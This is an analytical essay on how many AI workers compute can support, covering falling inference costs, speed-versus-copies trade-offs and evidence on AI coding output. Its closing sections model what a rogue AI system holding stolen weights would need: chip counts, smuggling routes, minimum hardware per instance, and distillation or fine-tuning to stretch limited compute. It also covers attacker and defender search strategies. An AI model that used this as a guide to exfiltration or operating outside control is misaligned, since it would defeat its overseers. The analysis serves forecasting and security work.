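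Developers may also be able to move the computation used for thinking back into training. They would let a model think at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the extra thinking, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, calling its neural network thousands of times to search ahead. The finished system had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without it, which is still professional strength. If language models can learn in the same way, each copy would again need little computing power to run, and the number of workers would rise again. Ord is unsure that they can, and as of October 2025 he had seen no lab succeed with the method.

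Epoch AI partly agrees with Ord in a reply to his later work on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason. It accepts that this training helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, but points out that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. A model that takes a thousand steps to do a week of human work may cost no more per hour of that work than one that takes ten steps to do an hour's. Redwood Research found this pattern in its data, where the cost per task rose with task length but not as a share of human cost.

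### How fast the cost is falling

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 40% a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

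A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model writes. A reasoning model can cost half as much per token and still cost five times as much to use if it writes ten times as many. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by their price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. On a set of science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimate for software engineering is less reliable because it rests on only 19 models.

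Part of that gain comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, which lower prices but don't help someone with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking at openly available models, which any company can sell, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about 3-fold a year from better software and models, which is the figure to use for chips that an owner already has.

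The same study found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending. In an extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI's o3 at its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI reasoning test, enough to pay an expert for ten hours at Greenblatt's rate. An owner who always runs the newest model at full effort may therefore complete fewer tasks each year, while one who keeps doing last year's tasks completes more.

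*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a much slower decline for the market as a whole. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or between 29% and 59% depending on the statistical method. Zhu averaged across many models instead of following the cheapest, and used list prices, which leave out discounts. The paper found no fall in the first seven months of 2026, although the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a modest one.

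The price per completed task matters most for counting workers, but Zhu's evidence on it is inconclusive. The August 2026 version of the paper reported a result for this price, which the November revision withdraws. The number of tokens each model uses per task was measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that figure to earlier months. The central estimates for the price range from a fall of 44% a year to more than a doubling, and all of them are compatible with no change.

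Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman made this estimate by looking for the cheapest option across models, thinking settings and token budgets. Zhu's result does not contradict it, because that result rests on data for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options. The 5- to 13-fold range is probably the best guide to how fast the cost of a fixed kind of task is falling, though answering benchmark questions is still quite different from doing a job.

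The table applies these rates to Greenblatt's 20,000 experts with spending held constant. The last column shows how long an AI that costs ten times as much as a person would take to fall to the same cost as a person.

| What falls in price | Yearly fall | Expert equivalents after one year | Time to match human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's faster guess | 50-fold | 1 million | 7 months |
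| Tokens at GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 800,000 | 7 months |
| Cheapest way to reach a given performance | 13-fold | 260,000 | 11 months |
| Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 100,000–200,000 | 12–17 months |
| The same, from better software and models only | 3-fold | 60,000 | 25 months |
| Average token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 33,000 | 4.5 years |

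None of these rates would end the expensive phase in three months. Prices would have to fall tenfold in that time, or 10,000-fold a year. Greenblatt's shortest estimate therefore depends on AI speeding up AI research enormously. If past trends continue, the phase is more likely to last a year or so.

### Difficulty and date

Applying the 3-fold rate to the 480,000 H100e behind Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers shows how much the number of workers depends on difficulty and date. The multiples in the table's first column are invented.

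| Tokens per hour of human work, relative to Epoch AI's estimate | October 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 7 million | 21 million | 63 million |
| 10 times | 700,000 | 2.1 million | 6.3 million |
| 100 times | 70,000 | 210,000 | 630,000 |
| 1,000 times | 7,000 | 21,000 | 63,000 |

The largest number is 9,000 times the smallest, although the chips are the same. A headcount means little without a date and a description of how hard the work is. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that new data centres could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That is a count of agents, and the number of people they could replace would be different for answering customers' emails and for designing a new chip.

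### When only one side's software improves

A software improvement that only one side has changes the balance of labour without moving a single chip. Suppose that one side has 990,000 H100e and the other has 10,000, and that both get 15 workers from each. The smaller side has 1% of the compute and 150,000 workers, against 14.85 million. If it then finds a way to do the same jobs with a tenth of the computation, it has 1.5 million workers, or 9.2% of the total, and still 1% of the compute. In general, for a side with a fraction s of the compute and software k times as efficient as its opponent's,

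share of workers = k × s ÷ (k × s + 1 − s)

With 10% of the compute and the same tenfold advantage, a side would have 53% of the workers.

A tenfold advantage equals about two years of ordinary progress at 3-fold a year. It lasts only until the other side copies the method or finds its own, and it may apply only to some kinds of work. The side with the advantage could also keep the same number of workers and let each one think ten times as long. By Ord's rule, that would help about as much as five times the pre-training, which could matter more than extra workers if the job had been too hard for the model.

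## Many slow workers or few fast ones

A thousand AI workers at human speed and a hundred at ten times that speed do the same amount of work in a day, if the work comes in separate pieces and no worker has to wait. On a single large job, the hundred fast workers usually finish first, because some steps have to follow others and extra workers cannot shorten them. But fast workers use chips less efficiently, so running every worker ten times as fast on the same chips leaves fewer than a tenth as many.

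### Steps that cannot be divided

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from automating only part of a job, also gives the time saved when workers can share only part of one. Suppose one worker has to do a fraction f of the job alone, and N workers, each s times as fast as a person, split the rest evenly. Compared with one person, they finish sooner by a factor of

speedup = s ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ N)

If 10% of the job can't be split among workers, a thousand workers at human speed finish about 10 times as fast as one person, and a hundred workers at ten times human speed finish about 92 times as fast. In the larger team, 999 workers sit idle for almost the whole job while one does the part that can't be split.

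| Indivisible part of the job | 1,000 workers at human speed | 100 workers at 10 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times sooner | 1,000 times sooner |
| 0.1% | 500 | 910 |
| 1% | 91 | 503 |
| 10% | 10 | 92 |

The teams tie only when the whole job can be divided. That comparison favors the fast team, because real chips that can run a thousand slow copies could not run a hundred fast ones. In Dean's calculation for *AI 2027*, 100,000 H100e can run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Even then, the fast copies finish a single job sooner if more than about one part in 31,000 of it cannot be divided, which is about an hour of a job that would take one slow copy three and a half years.

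The slow setting is better for an owner with a long queue of unrelated jobs, because it completes about 15 times as many jobs a week. This is true no matter how much of each job is indivisible.

### The parallelisation exponent

Few large jobs consist of one part for a single worker and another that any number can share. In research, the losses grow gradually as a team does. People duplicate each other's work, wait for results and spend time keeping each other informed. Economists describe this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

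output = speed × N^λ

The growth economist Charles Jones put such an exponent into a model of research in 1995, and economists call the duplication behind it "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, ten times as many workers produce ten times as much. If λ is 0.7, they produce five times as much, and if it is 0.4, 2.5 times as much. A thousand workers at human speed produce as much as a hundred at ten times that speed only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.7, the fast team produces twice as much.

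Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress sets λ at 0.7. Davidson calls it a parallelisation penalty, although a higher number means a smaller loss. Forecasters of automated AI research sometimes use 0.4 as a harsh case. The forum post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's model delayed full automation by five years on his best-guess settings and by two on his aggressive ones. At 0.1, ten times as many researchers would produce only 26% more, which is hard to believe of any field that keeps hiring researchers.

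Dean's two settings differ by a factor of 440 in copies and 30 in speed, so they produce the same amount when 440^λ = 30:

λ = ln 30 ÷ ln 440 ≈ 0.56

The fast setting produces more only if λ is below that.

| λ | What 440 times as many copies are worth | Setting that produces more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 times the output | Slow, by 15 times |
| 0.7 | 71 times | Slow, by 2.4 times |
| 0.56 | 30 times | Neither |
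| 0.4 | 11 times | Fast, by 2.6 times |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times | Fast, by 16 times |

The published values fall on both sides of the break-even point, so they don't show which extreme is better. The break-even point also depends on the hardware figures, and falls to 0.42 if delays between chips limit the fast copies to about 13 times the speed of the slow ones.

An owner can also choose a setting in between, which produces more than either extreme for most plausible values of λ. For early 2027, Dean's scenario has 4,000 chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. The same chips could run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens per second, or 4,000 copies at 1,350. By the formula, the middle setting produces the most when λ is between about 0.41 and 0.92. At 0.7, it produces 1.5 times as much as the slow setting and 3.5 times as much as the fast one.

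The May 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro lead to a similar conclusion at much lower speeds. Going from 13 to 26 tokens per second is worthwhile if λ is below 0.76, but going on to 37 is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.18. An owner who believed λ was 0.7 would therefore raise the speed to 26 tokens per second but no further.

Dean assumed a roughly even preference for speed and numbers through 2027. He expected a slight shift towards speed in 2028, as extra copies became less useful and new hardware reached data centres.

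Nobody knows whether an exponent drawn from human research applies to copies of a model. Some of the measured loss in human research comes from causes that would not affect copies. When a field grows, it bids up salaries, so doubling the spending less than doubles the number of researchers. It also has to hire less able people, while the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. The absence of both effects among copies suggests a higher λ for AI.

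The formula may also fail for large numbers of workers, because it implies that a big enough team could make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds that implausible. No number of today's engineers, he argues, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing and recombining their work. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, raise that limit, but making them is also research and takes time.

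If Trammell is right, a calculation with a constant λ could badly overstate what 440,000 copies can do on one problem. He calls the strength of these limits an important question that researchers have barely studied. As one test, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

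### Waiting for the outside world

Speed has its own limit. If a fraction w of the time a job takes goes on waiting for something the AI cannot hurry, an AI that thinks s times as fast finishes sooner by a factor of

speedup = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If a worker spends half its time waiting, thinking ten times faster makes it only 1.8 times as fast overall, and infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. Such waits are common. OpenAI reports that, over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

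Having more agents helps when they can wait for results at the same time. Ten agents can each start a day-long experiment in the morning and have ten results the next day. But one fast agent could start the same ten experiments within minutes, and the limit would then be how many experiments the available machines can run. More machines do not shorten any single experiment. Trammell points out that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run.

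### What happened when AI labour grew

Software companies have already added a lot of AI labour to their teams while keeping about the same human staff, and their records give some evidence of where the extra work is delayed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. His measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review and then added to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

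Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their preferred estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The estimated increase was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where the data are also consistent with no effect.

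AI use grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If spending were proportional to the number of AI workers, that would imply an exponent of about 0.18. But spending is a poor measure of that number, since some of the new spending probably replaced Cursor, a tool the company was phasing out and whose cost the figure omits. The pull requests also became larger, with the median growing from 35 to 61 lines.

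Review came under the most strain. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote at least one comment on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with code written by people.

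The company therefore got past its bottleneck mostly by giving the work to machines and checking less. Human review limits output only while the organisation requires it. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, but that measure misses many defects and is weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra work further, to finished software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work unattended.

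| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, mostly human. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is zero, a stage needs both in fixed proportions. If it is above 1, enough code could make up for almost any shortage of review. They estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is of little use without extra effort at later stages.

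An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the gain. If the output of one stage grew without limit while the effort at the next stayed the same, the next stage's output would rise by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage rise in its output, at the starting point, from 1% more input from the stage before. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by just 26%. If θ were 0.9, it would slightly more than double. (These values of θ are illustrations.) The formula leaves out that people with less code to write can move to review, which would soften the limit.

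More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The GitHub results cover mostly public projects, so they leave out much of the software that companies write for themselves.

An earlier measurement also found a small gain in output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes records of 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. It estimates that this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

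OpenAI has increased its use of agents even faster than the company that He and colleagues studied. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from $14 in late March to more than $600 by mid-August, an increase of over 40-fold in under five months. Tunguz concludes that the extra spending bought three times the work-hours, but his figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday was the level in August, not the increase since March.

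OpenAI reports that its researchers wrote more code, and that each ran more experiments in August than in any month since January 2025. The company also had many more chips by then, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, still. OpenAI expects research to speed up less than these counts suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

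All this evidence comes from AI working inside organisations where people choose the projects and approve the results. It is good evidence that a tenfold increase in AI labour can yield far less than ten times the finished work, but weak evidence on λ for agents that work without people, since most of the recorded losses occurred at stages carried out by people.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

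Copies of one model can cooperate in ways that people cannot. A new copy starts with everything in the model's weights, so it can take over another copy's notes, code and experiment records without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

Sharing one discovery with every copy takes little computing time. If all 440,000 slow copies in Dean's calculation read a 10,000-token report, they process 4.4 billion tokens, which would take the cluster less than four minutes even if reading a token required as much computation as writing one. But the copies can't share everything, because if each wrote such a report, every copy would have 4.4 billion tokens to read, and Dean gives each one room for about 20,000. Somebody has to decide which copy needs to know what, and that becomes harder as the number of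 copies grows.

Copies also share their blind spots. Trammell argues that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be closely correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard formula in statistics gives an idea of the cost. When N copies estimate something and their errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the average of their answers is as accurate as that of

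N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and 440,000 copies are still worth about five. The 0.2 is invented, but at any fixed correlation above zero the benefit of more copies soon runs out.

The problem is worst when copies check each other. A second copy may approve a mistake for the same reason the first one made it, and an attacker who finds a message that deceives one copy can send it to all the others. Different instructions or models would make the errors less alike. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams, though they are much less varied today.

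When copies tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them is less valuable, which favours running fewer copies faster. Shared mistakes do little harm when answers can be checked easily and reliably, because one correct answer among thousands is then enough. But checking doesn't help if every copy overlooks the idea needed for a correct answer.

### Speed and numbers in a conflict

Speed helps in responding to an intrusion because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A defender has to notice something odd, work out what the intruder has reached, cut off access and look again. Suppose the response takes 20 steps of 500 tokens each. A copy at 45 tokens per second spends 3.7 minutes writing, and one at 1,350 spends 7 seconds. Thousands of slow copies could investigate different machines at the same time but could not finish the sequence any sooner. If each step also includes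 five seconds of waiting for the network to respond, the totals are 5.4 and 1.8 minutes, so writing 30 times as fast makes the response only three times as fast.

Searching many systems for weaknesses is usually faster with many slow copies than with a few fast ones, since each system is a separate job. If checking one system takes a million tokens, 440,000 slow copies can check 440,000 systems in about six hours, while a thousand fast copies on the same chips would need almost four days.

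An attacker who needs only one way in may still prefer speed. The fast copies finish their first thousand systems in 12 minutes, while the slow ones report nothing for six hours. If one system in a hundred has a usable weakness, the fast copies find about ten in those 12 minutes and about 300 before the slow ones find any. If only one in 100,000 has it, the slow copies find about four in six hours, and the fast ones take about 20 hours on average to find the first. The fast copies find a weakness sooner, on average, if more than roughly one system in 30,000 has one, because they can check about 30,000 systems in six hours.

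A defender who has to close every weakness must keep searching after finding the first, so the number of copies matters more to the defender in this kind of search. Repairs may then have to wait for people to approve them or for machines to restart, and using more copies or faster ones does not shorten those delays.

Owners can split their chips between fast and slow copies. Of Dean's 1,000 chips, ten could run ten fast copies ready to respond to intrusions, and the other 990 could run about 436,000 slow copies searching for weaknesses.

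## What a rogue system needs once it has the weights

A rogue system needs a model and chips to run it on before it can choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. If it stole the weights, it would not have to train a model itself. Training takes far more chips than running the finished model, so a share of the world's compute too small to train a frontier model might still run a large AI workforce.

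In Epoch AI's formula, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Suppose c is 1 and one side has 1% of its rival's chips. If it trains its own model, both I and T are a hundredth of the rival's, so it produces 0.01% as much. If it steals and runs the rival's model instead, it produces 1% as much, a hundred times more than with its own model. This multiple is larger for a thief with a smaller share of chips, although the formula probably holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

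Ord points out that inference also does not need the large, centralised data centres that big pre-training runs require.

### A workforce on 20,000 H100e

Suppose a rogue system controls 0.1% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 20,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's central estimate of just under 15 human-equivalent workers per H100e, those chips could do the work of about 290,000 people. Epoch's interval runs from roughly 17,000 to 12 million people.

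Training a model with 5×10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take about two years. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they perform 7.9×10^18 FLOP per second between them:

5×10^26 ÷ 7.9×10^18 ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The argument works best for that run. Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates for many models, along with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The last column below shows the same calculation for five of these models.

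| Model | Released | ECI | Training FLOP | Time on 20,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1×10^25 | 31 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 3.3×10^25 | 48 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5×10^26 | 2 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6×10^25 | 97 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8×10^24 | 8 days |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but 20,000 H100e are clearly enough to train a capable model. Repeating the training run of Kimi K2.5, which scores about as well as Grok 4, would take little more than a week on that many.

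But repeating a training run is much easier than designing one. A developer first needs the training data, the software and the results of many costly experiments. A thief who steals the weights needs none of these and also avoids the run itself. The table also omits the leading models of 2026, because Epoch gives no training compute for them. If they took much more compute than GPT-5, 20,000 H100e would be far too few to build one from scratch.

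The figure of 290,000 workers is probably too high for a system with no human staff. Agents at OpenAI often need a person to step in, and a rogue system would have to do without that help or use more chips to check and retry its work.

### How large 20,000 H100e is

Renting that many H100e at $3 an hour each would cost $1.4 million a day. At the average power draw of OpenAI's chips in late 2025, they would use about 22 megawatts, roughly as much as 18,000 American homes. That many H100e is a lot for one hidden user but very little for the industry, since Colossus 1 alone has 14 times as many.

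Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and 33 times the 20,000 in the example.

Epoch combined two estimates. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to give a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. Both have wide ranges, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that outsiders had detected about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

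Trade records offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest alleged smuggling case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it covers only one route and cannot narrow the range much.

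The smuggling estimate covers chips moved by human organisations with money, staff and customers. It shows that many times more than 20,000 chips can go where the authorities do not want them. It is not evidence that an AI system could divert any chips itself, and the smuggled chips already have owners who use them.

### The smallest useful amount of hardware

To run an instance, a rogue system needs at least enough chips to hold all the model's weights in memory. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for an H100 and 640 for a standard eight-chip server. One server can therefore hold Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights, with 140 gigabytes left for the text that its copies are working on.

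Larger models need more servers. According to the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The table also includes the imaginary 10-trillion-parameter model from *AI 2027*, because developers rarely publish the size of their best models.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at half a byte each | Fewest 8-chip H100 servers | Instances on 20,000 H100s |
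|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 2 | 1,250 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 3 | 833 |
| *AI 2027* model | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 8 | 312 |

One instance therefore needs between 8 and 64 H100s, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of a "few dozen" GPUs. Eight H100s are 0.00004% of the world's stock. At the central rate, those eight would do the work of about 120 people.

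Weaker models need even less. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

### Why older and scattered chips yield less

Two sets of chips with the same H100e can hold very different numbers of copies. A rack of 72 GB200 chips counts as about 180 H100e. According to Epoch AI, it has 13.4 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Ordinary H100 servers totaling 180 H100e have slightly more of both, but each server needs its own set of weights, while the rack's chips can share one.

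For Kimi K2.6, the weights fill 4% of the rack's memory and 78% of each server's. Each copy needs about 0.9 gigabytes to store 25,000 tokens of text, so the rack has room for nearly 15,000 copies, while the 22 or 23 servers have room for about 3,600 in total. At 20,000 H100e, racks could hold 1.6 million copies and servers 400,000. Total output falls by a smaller proportion than the number of copies when the chips spend most of their time on arithmetic, as they do when reading a lot of new text. Agents that keep returning to stored text depend more on memory.

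The servers are also worse for running copies quickly. Once a batch is large enough to use nearly all of the model's experts, generating each token requires reading nearly all 500 gigabytes. At its rated bandwidth, an H100 server can do this at most 54 times a second, and the rack about 1,150 times. Delays between chips would keep the rack well below that limit, but it could still run its copies much faster than a server could.

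Spreading one instance over several servers gets around the memory limit, but the links between servers are slower. Each chip in an H100 server can exchange 450 gigabytes per second with the others in that server, but only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second with chips in other servers. *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, by the commercial analyst firm Signal65, reports that eight-chip systems from both Nvidia and AMD reach a performance limit when they run DeepSeek-R1 on more than one server, because their chips wait for data from each other.

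Communication delays are much worse when the chips are far apart. Suppose messages take 10 milliseconds to travel between two sites. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token when its chips share every layer, so it would spend more than three seconds on each token. Putting half the layers at each site cuts this to one round trip per token, or 20 milliseconds, which still limits each copy to 50 tokens per second before any computing time. Running a complete copy at each site avoids these delays, but then a site with fewer than the minimum number of chips cannot run the model.

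A rogue system with 20,000 H100e in one modern data centre would therefore have a much larger workforce than one with the same total in scattered older machines. The system with scattered machines might have to run a smaller model on many of them or leave them idle.

### Models that need a lot of inference

Ord questions how much the weights are worth. If training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5 and developers get further gains by using 100 times as much inference compute, a thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would make up most of the cost of running the model at scale. In the 20,000-H100e example, using 100 times as much compute for each hour of human work would cut the workforce from 290,000 to 2,900.

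This objection is strongest against a thief who wants to sell AI services or replace a large staff. A company could pay for access to a model if that cost less than stealing one. If nobody will sell access to a rogue system, stolen weights may be worth having even if it can run only a few thousand AI workers with them.

Ord also describes an exception for a thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. Such a thief has enough computing power for heavy inference on those tasks. More models are therefore dangerous if stolen, because the extra inference can bring a weaker model up to the required level.

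If 1% of the hours of work need 100 times the usual compute and the rest need the usual amount, the average compute per hour roughly doubles. The workforce in the example then falls to about 146,000, compared with 2,900 if every hour needed 100 times the usual compute.

Developers also have commercial reasons to make models cheap to run. Epoch AI lists two ways to do this by spending more on training: using more data than would make the best use of training compute, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that developers of recent open models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Someone who steals such a model gets the benefit of the extra training and can run more copies on the same chips.

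Long reasoning and repeated attempts take as much computing power for a rogue system as for the developer. If both have the same weights, the side with more chips can let its AI workers think longer about each problem, so they may be more capable as well as more numerous.

### How fast a stolen model falls behind

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while its developer keeps building better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so anyone who had stolen GPT-5 at its release would have been 16 points behind 13 months later.

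Stolen weights lose their advantage once models that anyone can download catch up. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The estimates of four and seven months probably differ because the frontier advances in jumps, so a new open model can match a fairly recent closed one and still be well below the latest. A model stolen when it was the best available would therefore lose its advantage over free models in roughly four to seven months. GPT-5 may have kept its advantage a little longer. Kimi K2.6, released eight months after it, scored 152, although the uncertainty ranges of the two models' scores overlap.

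The gap is similar for hacking and defending computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. In earlier tests, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

A rogue system could stay only several months behind the frontier, without training anything, by downloading each new open model. But a downloaded model would not be a copy of the rogue system and might not pursue the same aims, so the rogue system would have to direct and check it, as a company does with a model it buys.

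A model also keeps its abilities when it falls behind the frontier. An AI that could find a weakness in a program last year can still find it this year if nobody has fixed it. A model half a year behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The defenders' computing power is likely to grow in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Another year like that would reduce a fixed 20,000 H100e from 0.1% of the total to 0.03%. If better software and models also let everyone else get three times as much work from each chip, and the rogue system made no such gains, its labour relative to theirs would fall to a ninth of what it was. In practice, the rogue system could use some of the improvements, since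 much of the software for running models is public.

### If the model needs more training

Some jobs may require knowledge or skills that the stolen model lacks. A copy can read new material, but unless it keeps notes, it loses what it has read when its working text fills up. To make a lasting change to the model, the rogue system would have to train it further. The objection is that this training needs the compute that the theft was supposed to save.

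A rogue system that has the weights needs very little computing power to make modest changes to the model. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new text, at the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6×10^21 FLOP, which a thousand well-connected H100s could do in about four hours. The original training run, at 5×10^26 FLOP, was more than 80,000 times larger.

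Reinforcement learning can take far more compute. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 after pre-training, which would occupy all 20,000 H100e for five months. He cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If so, Epoch's total for Grok 4's training compute implies that reinforcement learning took 2.5×10^26 FLOP, or a year on the same chips. The chips could do little other work during that time. Ord says the training does not seem to have improved Grok 4 much, so large gains in general ability might take a lot of compute even for someone who starts with good weights.

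Distillation is a less compute-intensive way to get more from the chips. Suppose the stolen model writes a trillion tokens of examples, and the rogue system uses them to train a smaller model with 10 billion active parameters. At the throughput behind Epoch's central rate, 20,000 H100e would take about 30 hours to generate the examples and two more to train the small model. These sizes are invented, and a real project might spend most of its time choosing and checking the examples. Each token from the small model would take a tenth of the arithmetic needed for a token from a model with 100 billion active parameters.

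Smaller models need less hardware but are somewhat less capable. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on one H100. Epoch AI scores it at 141, nine points below GPT-5, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the recent rate. A rogue system could use models of this size for routine work and keep its best hardware for the full model.

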